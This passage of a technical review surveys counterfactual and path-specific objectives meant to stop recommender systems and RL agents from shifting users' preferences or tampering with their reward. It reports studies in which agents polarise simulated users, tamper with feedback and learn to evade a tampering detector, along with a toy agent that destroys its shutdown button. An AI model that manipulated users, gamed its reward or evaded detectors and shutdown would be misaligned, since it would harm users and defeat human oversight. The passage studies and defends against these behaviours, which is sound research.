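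A random feed still influences people, though, and its influence depends on the catalogue. If four fifths of the posts on a site are political, a random feed is mostly a political feed. This may be why Carroll, Dragan and colleagues don't present natural shifts as an ideal to aim for. They treat them as one example of a "safe shift", a change that they trust not to be particularly harmful, and regard large departures from safe shifts as a reason to investigate. They measure a departure by

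Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

where xₜ is a list of numbers describing the post that the user picks at step t, uₜ describes the user's preferences, and their product is how engaging the post is for that user. The formula compares the engagement of the real user with that of the same user after a safe shift, for the same posts.

They also try using the user's initial preferences as the safe baseline, but call this very crude because a system that minimised the distance from those preferences would act to keep users as they were. In this formula, the real user picks the posts and the imputed user scores them, so the system does better if the real user keeps picking what their original self would have liked. A path-specific objective would avoid this by having the imputed user both pick and score the posts.

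Carroll, Dragan and colleagues forecast preferences under a feed the operator has never run by training a model on logs of what users saw and picked. The model estimates each user's next preferences, and an assumed formula converts these into the probability of picking each post. Training adjusts the model until the predicted picks match the logs. The designer can then show random posts to simulated users and track how their preferences change. The method works better if the logs come from many different recommenders. The logs don't record preferences, so a wrong formula can lead to wrong estimates of them. In their simulations, a worse formula also predicted users' picks less well, which an operator could check.

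Having no feed is closer to what people usually mean by leaving someone alone, and researchers can test it by paying people to stay away. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But people who leave one site may spend the time on another, where a different recommender influences them.

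Yesterday's policy can perpetuate itself if operators use it as the baseline, which they may want to do because they have the most data about the recommender they already run. If yesterday's recommender showed political posts, the baseline chance of becoming political is 0.9, and the political item wins by 0.83 to 0.33. If it showed cooking posts, the chance is 0.1, and the cooking item wins by 0.57 to 0.27. In both cases, the new recommender does what the old one did, and its effect on users becomes part of the next baseline, even though no version had an incentive to influence anyone.

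### Restarting the baseline at every step

Researchers who want to stop robots from causing unnecessary damage also need baselines. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent gets extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If it breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer complete a task that involves putting flowers in that vase. With this reward alone, an agent in a simulated restaurant takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eaten sushi can't be used in a future task. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They prevent it by comparing the agent with a baseline of standing still, so that it gets no extra reward for saving things that would have been lost anyway.

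Their baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or good, whereas Farquhar and colleagues ask for a default policy that the designer trusts. Their weaker requirement makes sense for a robot in a restaurant, since the robot isn't responsible for what customers would have done without it. It makes less sense for a company whose default is its own previous recommender.

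Krakovna and colleagues also compare two ways of running a baseline. In initial mode, the baseline starts at the beginning of the task and runs alongside the agent. In stepwise mode, it restarts at each step from the state the agent has just left. They illustrate the difference with an agent that has to open the door of a house to go to a shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

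In stepwise mode, with a forecast of delayed effects, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Initial mode compares the agent with one that never left the house, in which case the vase is intact, so closing the door is worthwhile.

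Initial mode can also lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken by default. Krakovna and colleagues still recommend initial mode, and suggest preventing this behaviour by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact.

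The formulas of Farquhar and colleagues start from the present state, so they reset the baseline at every step. Their simulation with fixed preferences, however, used the preferences from the start of training. For real users, the difference between these baselines could grow over time. Suppose an election gets a cooking fan interested in politics. An agent that freezes the user's current preferences each day will switch to political posts, which the user now clicks 9 times in 10. If those posts keep the interest alive after the election, the agent will keep sending them. A policy baseline that ran from the day the user joined might predict that the interest would fade, and the agent would then return to recipes. But after several years, that agent might be choosing posts for a predicted person who has little in common with the real user.

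Neither version gives a path-specific agent a reason to undo earlier harm to the user's preferences, because the objective gives no credit for effects that pass through those preferences. The recipes may revive the user's interest in cooking, but the agent doesn't choose them for that purpose.

### A budget for influence

Since a rule that allows no influence tends to allow no action either, a designer might permit a limited amount. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a budget for how far a system may move people's preferences from the course they would have taken under a reference policy π₀. The gap at step t is

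Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where d is some measure of distance between average preferences. A policy is acceptable only if

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

B is the total budget and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. The reference policy can depend on the setting. It might be minimal intervention for some services, but for an educational system the right comparison may be a human tutor.

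The proposal doesn't specify d, B, δ or π₀, or how to represent preferences, which *Constructive Alignment* treats as open research questions. The choice of reference policy can change the result a lot. Suppose d is the difference in the chance of being political, and a recommender holds that chance at 0.6 for thirty days. If the reference courses stay at the levels in the earlier table, the recommender uses 3 units of budget compared with a random feed (30 × 0.1) and 9 compared with no feed. It also uses 9 compared with yesterday's recommender, but for making users less political. If yesterday's recommender is the reference, a company's efforts to reverse its influence would therefore count against the budget, even though they are an improvement.

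The total also counts a lasting change again at every step, so teaching someone a permanent lesson adds more to the total the longer the period. Using a human tutor as the baseline makes the lesson add less, because the tutor's student would have learnt much of the same material. The limit δ is supposed to control how quickly preferences change, but as written it controls only the size of the gap, so a system could create the largest permitted gap in a single step.

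The budget compares averages, so it misses influence that cancels out. The operator who shows political posts to a random quarter of cooking fans uses none of the budget. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten. They want to compare the agent's effects with what this particular visitor would have done, rather than with an average over possible visits, but they are unsure how to do this outside a simulation.

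Unlike a path-specific objective, a budget limits side effects as well as deliberate influence. But it leaves the incentive to influence users in place, so an agent that maximises clicks will use its budget on whichever changes in users bring the most clicks. A designer could combine the two by training the agent on a path-specific objective and rejecting policies that exceed the budget. The two parts could use different baselines, because the objective requires a forecast of what a user would have wanted without the agent, while the budget requires a standard for how much a service may change people. For an online tutor, the objective's baseline might be a student who has had no lessons, and the budget's baseline might be a student who has had a good teacher.

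## Experiments on recommender systems and preference shift

The case for path-specific objectives depends on the assumptions that a recommender rewarded for clicks would learn to change its users' preferences, and that a different objective would prevent this. Researchers have tested both assumptions mostly on simulated users, whose preferences they can measure exactly and polarise without harming anyone.

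*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes an early test in which a program picked thirty political posts in a row for a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user was defined by three numbers, the chances of clicking on a post from each source. A strongly left-wing user started at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for the other two. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies suggesting that seeing a lot of opposing political content can make people more polarised.

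The program used Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to. It learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the thirty posts, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users had by then become more likely to click on. It used the same strategy for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Posts had no such effect on centrists, and the program mostly showed them what they already liked.

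A cruder program did about as well by recommending at random for the first ten posts and then staying with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. The learner therefore gained very little from manipulation, yet it settled on the same strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. An operator can't rule out manipulation just because it would barely improve a recommender's results.

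Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if posts had no effect on preferences. That hypothetical setting is much like the reduced graph in which a path-specific agent learns. The backlash was built into the experiment, so the experiment showed only that a standard algorithm would find and use it.

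### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

A recommender may also learn to change its users even if nobody trained it to look ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied programs trained only to predict the next click. Such a program would do better in the long run if its users became more predictable, but its training gives it no credit for making them so. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the measure of success stays the same.

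The change in their experiments was population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals it scores every copy and replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. It usually also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learns only from its latest prediction. But selection happens after several steps, when a copy's earlier choices have already affected its users, so copies that happened to make their users more predictable score well and are duplicated.

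Krueger and colleagues first showed this in a small game, in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent half a point more now but takes away a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect, and without selection it almost always did. With large populations and frequent selection, the agents often cooperated. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 at every step and one that always defects gets −1/2, so cooperators tend to survive selection. Cooperation corresponds to influencing users now to get more reward from them later.

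Agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step, before an act of cooperation could increase their later rewards. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favours these agents because an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and agents that did so get the higher rewards in the second row of the table. A version of Q-learning that ignored all future reward also learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a starting point that favoured this outcome. So an agent trained to ignore future reward may still act in ways that increase it.

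They then built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with more loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what the user will click on and puts one type of article at the top. The user's type then becomes more loyal, in proportion to its interest in that article, and more interested in articles of that type. The program adds 0.003 to this interest and rescales all ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, which slightly lowers the other nine each time. With only two interests, at 0.8 and 0.6, showing the first topic would change them to about 0.801 and 0.599.

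Krueger and colleagues ran twenty recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the users, and applied selection every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of user types visiting the site change faster.

Some of the extra change could come from accuracy alone, because a recommender that correctly predicts a user's favourite topic keeps showing it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection changed their users more than the others did, and at low accuracy they changed them less. This is better evidence that selection was rewarding the change itself. The pattern held as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

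### Moving recommenders between groups of users

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each recommender to a different copy of the users at every step, in a fixed rotation. When a recommender makes its users more predictable, the next one benefits, so selection no longer favours this behaviour. If there are more recommenders than steps between selections, none returns to the same users before the next selection.

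In the small game, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed on the simulated news site. Users changed about as fast and as far as they did without it, and without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the users start out identical but diverge, so what works for one copy may not work for the next.

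Farquhar and colleagues interpret swapping as an approximate policy baseline, in which other groups of users are used to estimate what would have happened to the recommender's own users. The approximation is poor because the groups drift apart instead of restarting from the recommender's current situation. The rotation also eventually returns each recommender to the same users, so it weakens the incentive to change them without removing it.

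### Path-specific scores on the same site

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on this news site, again with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each.

Since the incentive came from selection, they changed the score used to select recommenders. The new score measured how well a recommender would have done if its users' interests had followed a baseline, rather than how well it did with its actual users. They tried the random-feed, fixed-rule and frozen baselines described earlier.

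All three baselines slowed the drift in interests, the random-feed baseline slightly more than the others. Accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary score. Loyalty changed as much as before, as Farquhar and colleagues intended when they approved that path. The extra calculation increased training time by less than 15%.

The recommenders may have lost so little accuracy partly because users still became more predictable. Preferences on this site are not stable, in the sense used earlier, because people grow more interested in whatever they see. Even a policy that picked articles at random shifted preferences. An accurate recommender shifts them faster, even without an incentive to, because it keeps showing the same topics. The path-specific score removed only the part of the drift that selection had been rewarding.

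Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Farquhar and colleagues explain that changing users at every step delays learning but eventually makes a recommender more accurate, which increases drift.

Farquhar and colleagues measured drift by the angle between a user's starting interests and their current ones, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Under the site's update rule, a random feed should even out a user's interests, while a feed that keeps showing the favourite topic narrows them. Two feeds could therefore produce the same drift and leave users with very different tastes. They didn't score the changes as good or bad, because they don't claim to know which preferences are desirable.

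The experiment is also a limited test of the objective, because the individual recommenders never planned ahead. It shows that a path-specific score can correct a selection process, but not how the method performs with a recommender that plans a long sequence of posts.

### Penalising departures from a random feed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied recommenders that plan ahead, and wanted a safeguard that an operator could build from ordinary logs. In their simulation, each item's topic and each user's taste is a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose taste points in the same direction as its topic, and −1 to a user whose taste points in the opposite direction.

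Users begin with tastes around 130°. Their choices are more predictable when their tastes are near 80°, and most predictable near 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement by shifting their tastes towards 270°. For a user who is still at 130°, an item at 270° has a value of about −0.77. Tastes change according to a model adapted from economics, in which people move towards tastes they expect to be convenient. For example, someone who expects a feed full of one topic will get more out of it by coming to like that topic.

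With a random feed, users' tastes mostly drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove them to 270°. One trained only on immediate engagement pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

To prevent this, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders on a penalised objective:

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + xₜ · u₀ + xₜ · uₜ(random)]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t. The first term is its value to the user as they are now, the second its value to the user as they were at the start, and the third its value to the user as they would have become with a random feed. In the first experiments, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues calculated the scores with full knowledge of how tastes change:

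| Recommender | Actual engagement | Value to original tastes | Value to random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised, immediate only | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Penalised reinforcement learning has the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum, so this mainly confirms that the training worked. The separate columns are more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would have been indifferent to under their original preferences and would have disliked under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The penalty reversed this and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe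 the loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement may disagree.

The penalised objective still includes actual engagement, so the recommender still gains something by changing its users. The size of this remaining incentive depends on the weights. Write e for actual engagement, e₀ for the value to original tastes and eᵣ for the value to random-feed tastes. A penalty on the gap between actual engagement and each of the other two gives

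e − ν₁(e − e₀) − ν₂(e − eᵣ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)e + ν₁e₀ + ν₂eᵣ

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the strengths of the penalties. The equal weights in the experiment correspond to setting both to one third, which leaves a third of the weight on actual engagement. If ν₁ and ν₂ added up to 1, actual engagement would drop out. Even then, the recommender could gain by influencing what the real user picks.

The weights also affect which policy in the table scores higher. Suppose actual engagement has a weight of 1 and the other two terms each have a weight of w. Ordinary reinforcement learning then scores 7.49 − 1.17w and the penalised version scores 5.28 + 10.78w. If w is below about 0.18, ordinary reinforcement learning, which drives users to 270°, scores higher. A path-specific objective does not depend on getting such a weight right, because the agent gets no reward from changes in the user's tastes.

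### Learning the user model from logs

An operator doesn't know how users' tastes change, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues repeated the exercise with their user model, which they trained on logs of feeds and picks. They generated 10,000 ten-pick sequences, using 7,500 for training and the rest for checking.

Recommenders trained on this model did nearly as well as those trained on the simulated users. Ordinary reinforcement learning got 6.40 for engagement and 3.36 for the sum when scored with the true preferences, while the penalised version got 5.48 and 15.52. So the penalty worked even though the recommender was trained only on a model of the users.

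The learned model was less reliable as a safety check. For the unpenalised recommender just mentioned, it estimated a sum of 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and put the value to random-feed tastes at +1.48 when the true value was −1.83. For the penalised recommender, its estimate of the sum was close, at 15.15. The model still ranked the two correctly, which may be enough for an operator who only wants to compare recommenders. But an operator who approved any recommender above a fixed score could approve a manipulative one, because the model overestimated most for the recommender that changed its users most.

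The experimental conditions also favoured the method. In half of the training data, the recommender had shown a completely even mix of topics four times out of five, which is close to the random feed whose effects the model was later used to predict. Few commercial logs are likely to contain so much data from a nearly random feed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also tested the model with a wrong formula for how tastes lead to picks, which misjudged how predictable users are at different points on the circle. The estimates of users' tastes remained close to the best possible ones, but they got worse as the errors in the formula grew. The test covered only these estimates. No recommender was trained with the wrong formula, so it remains unclear how much such an error would damage the penalty.

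A more basic problem is that different tastes can lead to the same choices, in which case no amount of logged data would be enough to tell which tastes users have. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found that this caused no trouble in their simulation, where they had restricted the shapes the model's estimates could take.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

These simulations differ in their basic assumptions about how people respond to what they see. Suppose a recommender keeps showing right-wing posts to a left-wing user. The user becomes keener on left-wing posts in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, but would become more interested in right-wing posts on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. A strategy that polarises users in the first simulation would therefore have the opposite effect in the second.

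Users might also resist having their preferences shifted. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who notice when their opinions have moved too far from where they began and cut their chance of clicking by a fixed factor each time. If both the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from their original opinion, their chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run, and the feed then affects them only through their friends. A recommender would lose clicks by shifting users like these, so it would have less incentive to do so. But the model assumes that people remember their original opinions and can tell how far they have moved.

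A simulation can therefore show whether a training method will exploit a way of changing users, if one exists, and whether a new objective prevents this. It can also test methods of estimating preferences, since the true preferences are known. But these tests all assume a particular model of how users respond. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they designed their simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ.

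### Field experiments on feeds

Experiments on real users have so far given mixed results on whether feeds change people. A series of studies run with Meta altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, for example by putting posts in chronological order or showing fewer from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these studies found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

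Stray and colleagues did find an effect in a six-month experiment. They recruited 9,386 people in the United States around the 2024 presidential election and gave most of them one of five alternative ranking algorithms for Facebook, Reddit and X. One algorithm promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

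On average, the new algorithms took about 1.5 points, on a 100-point scale, off the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one. This gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year. The result was barely statistically significant and was one of ten main outcomes, so chance could have played a part. But Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar reduction of 2.1 points in a ten-day experiment on X, published in 2025. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, on well-being or on knowledge of the news.

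People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit with the new, less polarising algorithms, but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The algorithms ran in a desktop browser extension, so they didn't affect what people saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted the algorithms for everyone.

Their approach is almost the opposite of a path-specific objective. They decided that hostility between parties should be lower and chose algorithms that might reduce it. A path-specific objective is meant for designers who don't want to make that kind of decision, and it would give a recommender no more credit for reducing hostility than for increasing it.

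The strongest sign that a commercial algorithm can shift opinions comes from an experiment on the social media site X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the site's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to the journal's regional news site, Nature Asia (2026).

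Gauthier and colleagues report that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed used the site more and moved towards conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch did not measurably change which party they identified with. In a summary published by the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

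Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. This may be why the Meta studies found no such effect, since they took the algorithm away from people it might already have influenced.

The same asymmetry makes it hard to establish a baseline. An operator might switch the recommender off for some users to find out what they would be like without it. If its effects persist, the operator will mistake the preferences it shaped for the users' natural ones. New users would make a better comparison group.

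Neither experiment shows whether the algorithms changed people because this increased engagement. The change in opinion on X could have been a side effect of the feed showing more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. This matters because a path-specific objective removes only the influence that the reward encourages. To measure that influence, an operator could train two recommenders on the same logs, one to maximise clicks over several months and the other to maximise the clicks it would get if users' tastes followed a baseline. The operator would then randomly assign new users to the two recommenders and compare how their opinions changed.

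## How other counterfactual designs protect human judgment

Path-specific objectives score an agent as if people's preferences had developed without it. Several other designs also use a hypothetical value to compute the score. Most were designed to stop agents from tampering with their own reward, but they also apply when the reward comes from a person's judgment. We can compare them by what they replace with a hypothetical value, where that value comes from, and which incentives they remove or leave in place. Farquhar and colleagues treat most of these designs, along with the environment swapping and frozen preferences discussed earlier, as special cases of path-specific objectives.

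### Ignoring one channel

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) considers an agent whose action A affects an outcome C partly through some variable B, such as a shutdown button. The aim is for the agent to maximise its utility U(C) while ignoring any effect its action has through B.

The agent chooses a distribution d, which gives each action a probability. To test d against an alternative d′, we compute

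v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The channel B responds to an action drawn from d, while everything else responds to an action drawn separately from d′. The agent's choice d is optimal if, with the channel's response to d held fixed, no d′ scores higher than d. At least one optimal d always exists, though it may be hard to compute.

In one example, an agent makes paperclips and humans can press a button to tell it to stop. If nobody presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, the utility rewards shutting down.

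| Action | Button pressed? | Utility with button held unpressed | Utility with button held pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, after which humans press the button | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. The channel-ignoring agent gets no credit for keeping the button unpressed, so destroying it only loses the agent a paperclip. But no single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed it would do better to make paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, humans press the button, and with the button pressed it would do better to shut down. The optimal agent therefore shuts down half the time and makes 10 paperclips the other half. The button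 then has an even chance of being pressed, and both actions score 5.

The agent never gets that 5. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, and the utility is 0. When it makes paperclips, humans press the button, and the utility is also 0. The agent has lost its reason to interfere with the button, but its behaviour no longer matches whether humans press the button.

The design can also make an agent ignore evidence about the button. In an example from the discussion of the post, the agent sees a coin land and then makes a paperclip or a staple. Humans press the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press it, a staple is worth 2 if they don't, and anything else is worth nothing. Making a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails would average 2.5. But the calculation treats the state of the button as independent of the coin, so the agent always makes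 paperclips and averages 1.5. For the same reason, an agent that saw someone reaching for the button would not start preparing to shut down.

A path-specific objective avoids this problem if the observed state includes the coin, because the objective uses that state to predict the button. The prediction excludes only the effect of the agent's own action.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes fixing the probabilities of B in advance instead of deriving them from the agent's behaviour. This removes the circularity, but a commenter objected that the fixed probabilities may have little to do with real life. If they come from a policy under which nobody would press the button, the agent will be confident that nobody has pressed it, so it won't check.

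Another commenter found a loophole. The agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. An unpressed button then means that it has won. Since the formula gives the unpressed button a fixed probability, the agent counts itself as a lottery winner with at least that probability. Taylor and Olah's definition doesn't have this loophole, because it intervenes on the button, and keeping the button unpressed doesn't affect whether the agent wins the lottery.

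### Rating an action that the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) begin with a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a rating and could learn to change the user into someone who gives high ratings. To prevent this, they have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The supervisor's rating takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next rating.

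Suppose the assistant can help or flatter the user. The user's honest rating is 1 for help and 0 for flattery, but flattery puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to whatever rating they give next. If the user rates what the assistant did, it gets 1 for helping and 5 for flattering. If the assistant instead uses decoupled approval and flatters half the time, the user's mood adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both actions, so help scores 3.5 and flattery 2.5. Help scores 1 point more than flattery however often the assistant flatters.

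Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, a kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts the probability of each action directly. Write δ(k) for the honest rating of the queried action k, c for the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) for the probability of choosing k. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)]

The term with c disappears because ∇log π(k) averages to zero over the queried actions and c doesn't depend on which action the agent asked about.

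The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
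| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. In a Q-learning version, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes and learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

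The proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. Suppose flattery convinces the user that flattery is good for them, instead of improving their mood, and so adds 5 to the ratings of flattery alone. If the agent flatters with probability q, flattery now scores 5q on average and help still scores 1, so flattery scores higher once q is above 0.2. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some protection would remain if such actions were rare enough. But persuasion often works this way, by changing what people think of a particular thing, so the assumption seems much safer for tampering with blocks than for changing people's opinions.

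### The reward function that would have existed

The designer can also replace the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards the agent for collecting rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

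With a counterfactual reward function, the designer chooses a safe policy. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become under that policy, then uses that function to score what it actually does. In the example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have switched the reward to diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

We can draw this as a twin graph, two copies of the causal graph that share the same chance events. One copy shows what happens when the agent acts, and the other shows what would have happened under the safe policy. The agent's reward depends on the objects in the first copy and on the reward function in the second, which its actions can't affect.

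Freezing the present reward function would not work as well here. The agent would have no reason to switch the tiles. But if it planned for how its later self would behave, it would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because a correction would make its later self stop.

The counterfactual agent still has a reason to find out what the reward function would have been. This is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The agent may also ignore corrections that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as objections to something the agent has just done.

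Counterfactual reward functions assume that the reward function is private to the agent, so it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. This assumption is the main difficulty in applying them to human preferences, which affect the world because people act on them. If changing the user's tastes led the user to fetch more diamonds, an agent with a counterfactual reward function would still gain by changing them. A path-specific objective removes this incentive too, because it uses the hypothetical preferences both to predict what people do and to score the result.

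### Learning a goal without influencing it

Some agents start out uncertain about their goal and learn it while they act. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask when such an agent can influence what it learns. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if it satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the full history of what the agent did and saw, and μ is a possible environment. The environment determines which reward function is right, or at least how likely each one is, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about which environment it is in.

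The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the goal, or 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal. If the parents always agree, the child learns the same goal from either one. But if the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

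A weaker requirement is that the agent's behaviour must not change the average reward function it expects to learn. Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggability and use a chess example to show why it isn't enough. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

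Armstrong and colleagues use the same idea as the counterfactual reward function to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write the note itself, but doing so achieves nothing if we instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been written there had we never switched it on.

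This was tested in a small grid world based on the child's choice, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer defined the correct goal. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, or gave both goals equal weight if it asked neither.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Ordinary agent, by its own score | Ordinary agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
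|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely from each parent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because banking becomes the goal only when the agent hears her answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and heads for the banker's money, so that half of that reward still counts. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

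This protection makes the goal harder to revise. Armstrong and colleagues say a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, so the designers have to work out much of it in advance. The designers would also have to define what counts as asking a parent.

Armstrong and colleagues regard the counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed in 2017, as a version of the same idea. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. As Uesato and colleagues describe the design, the oracle is trained only on answers that no human supervisor sees. Suppose an oracle forecasts share prices. If investors read its forecasts, it could earn a reward by making a forecast that comes true because they believe it. Scoring it only on forecasts that nobody reads removes this incentive.

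The oracle therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Such a forecast can be wrong once people read it. For instance, if the oracle predicts that a road will be empty, many drivers may take it. The design also can't learn from people's ratings, since they would have to read an answer to rate it, so it doesn't suit assistants trained that way.

### Penalties for changing people

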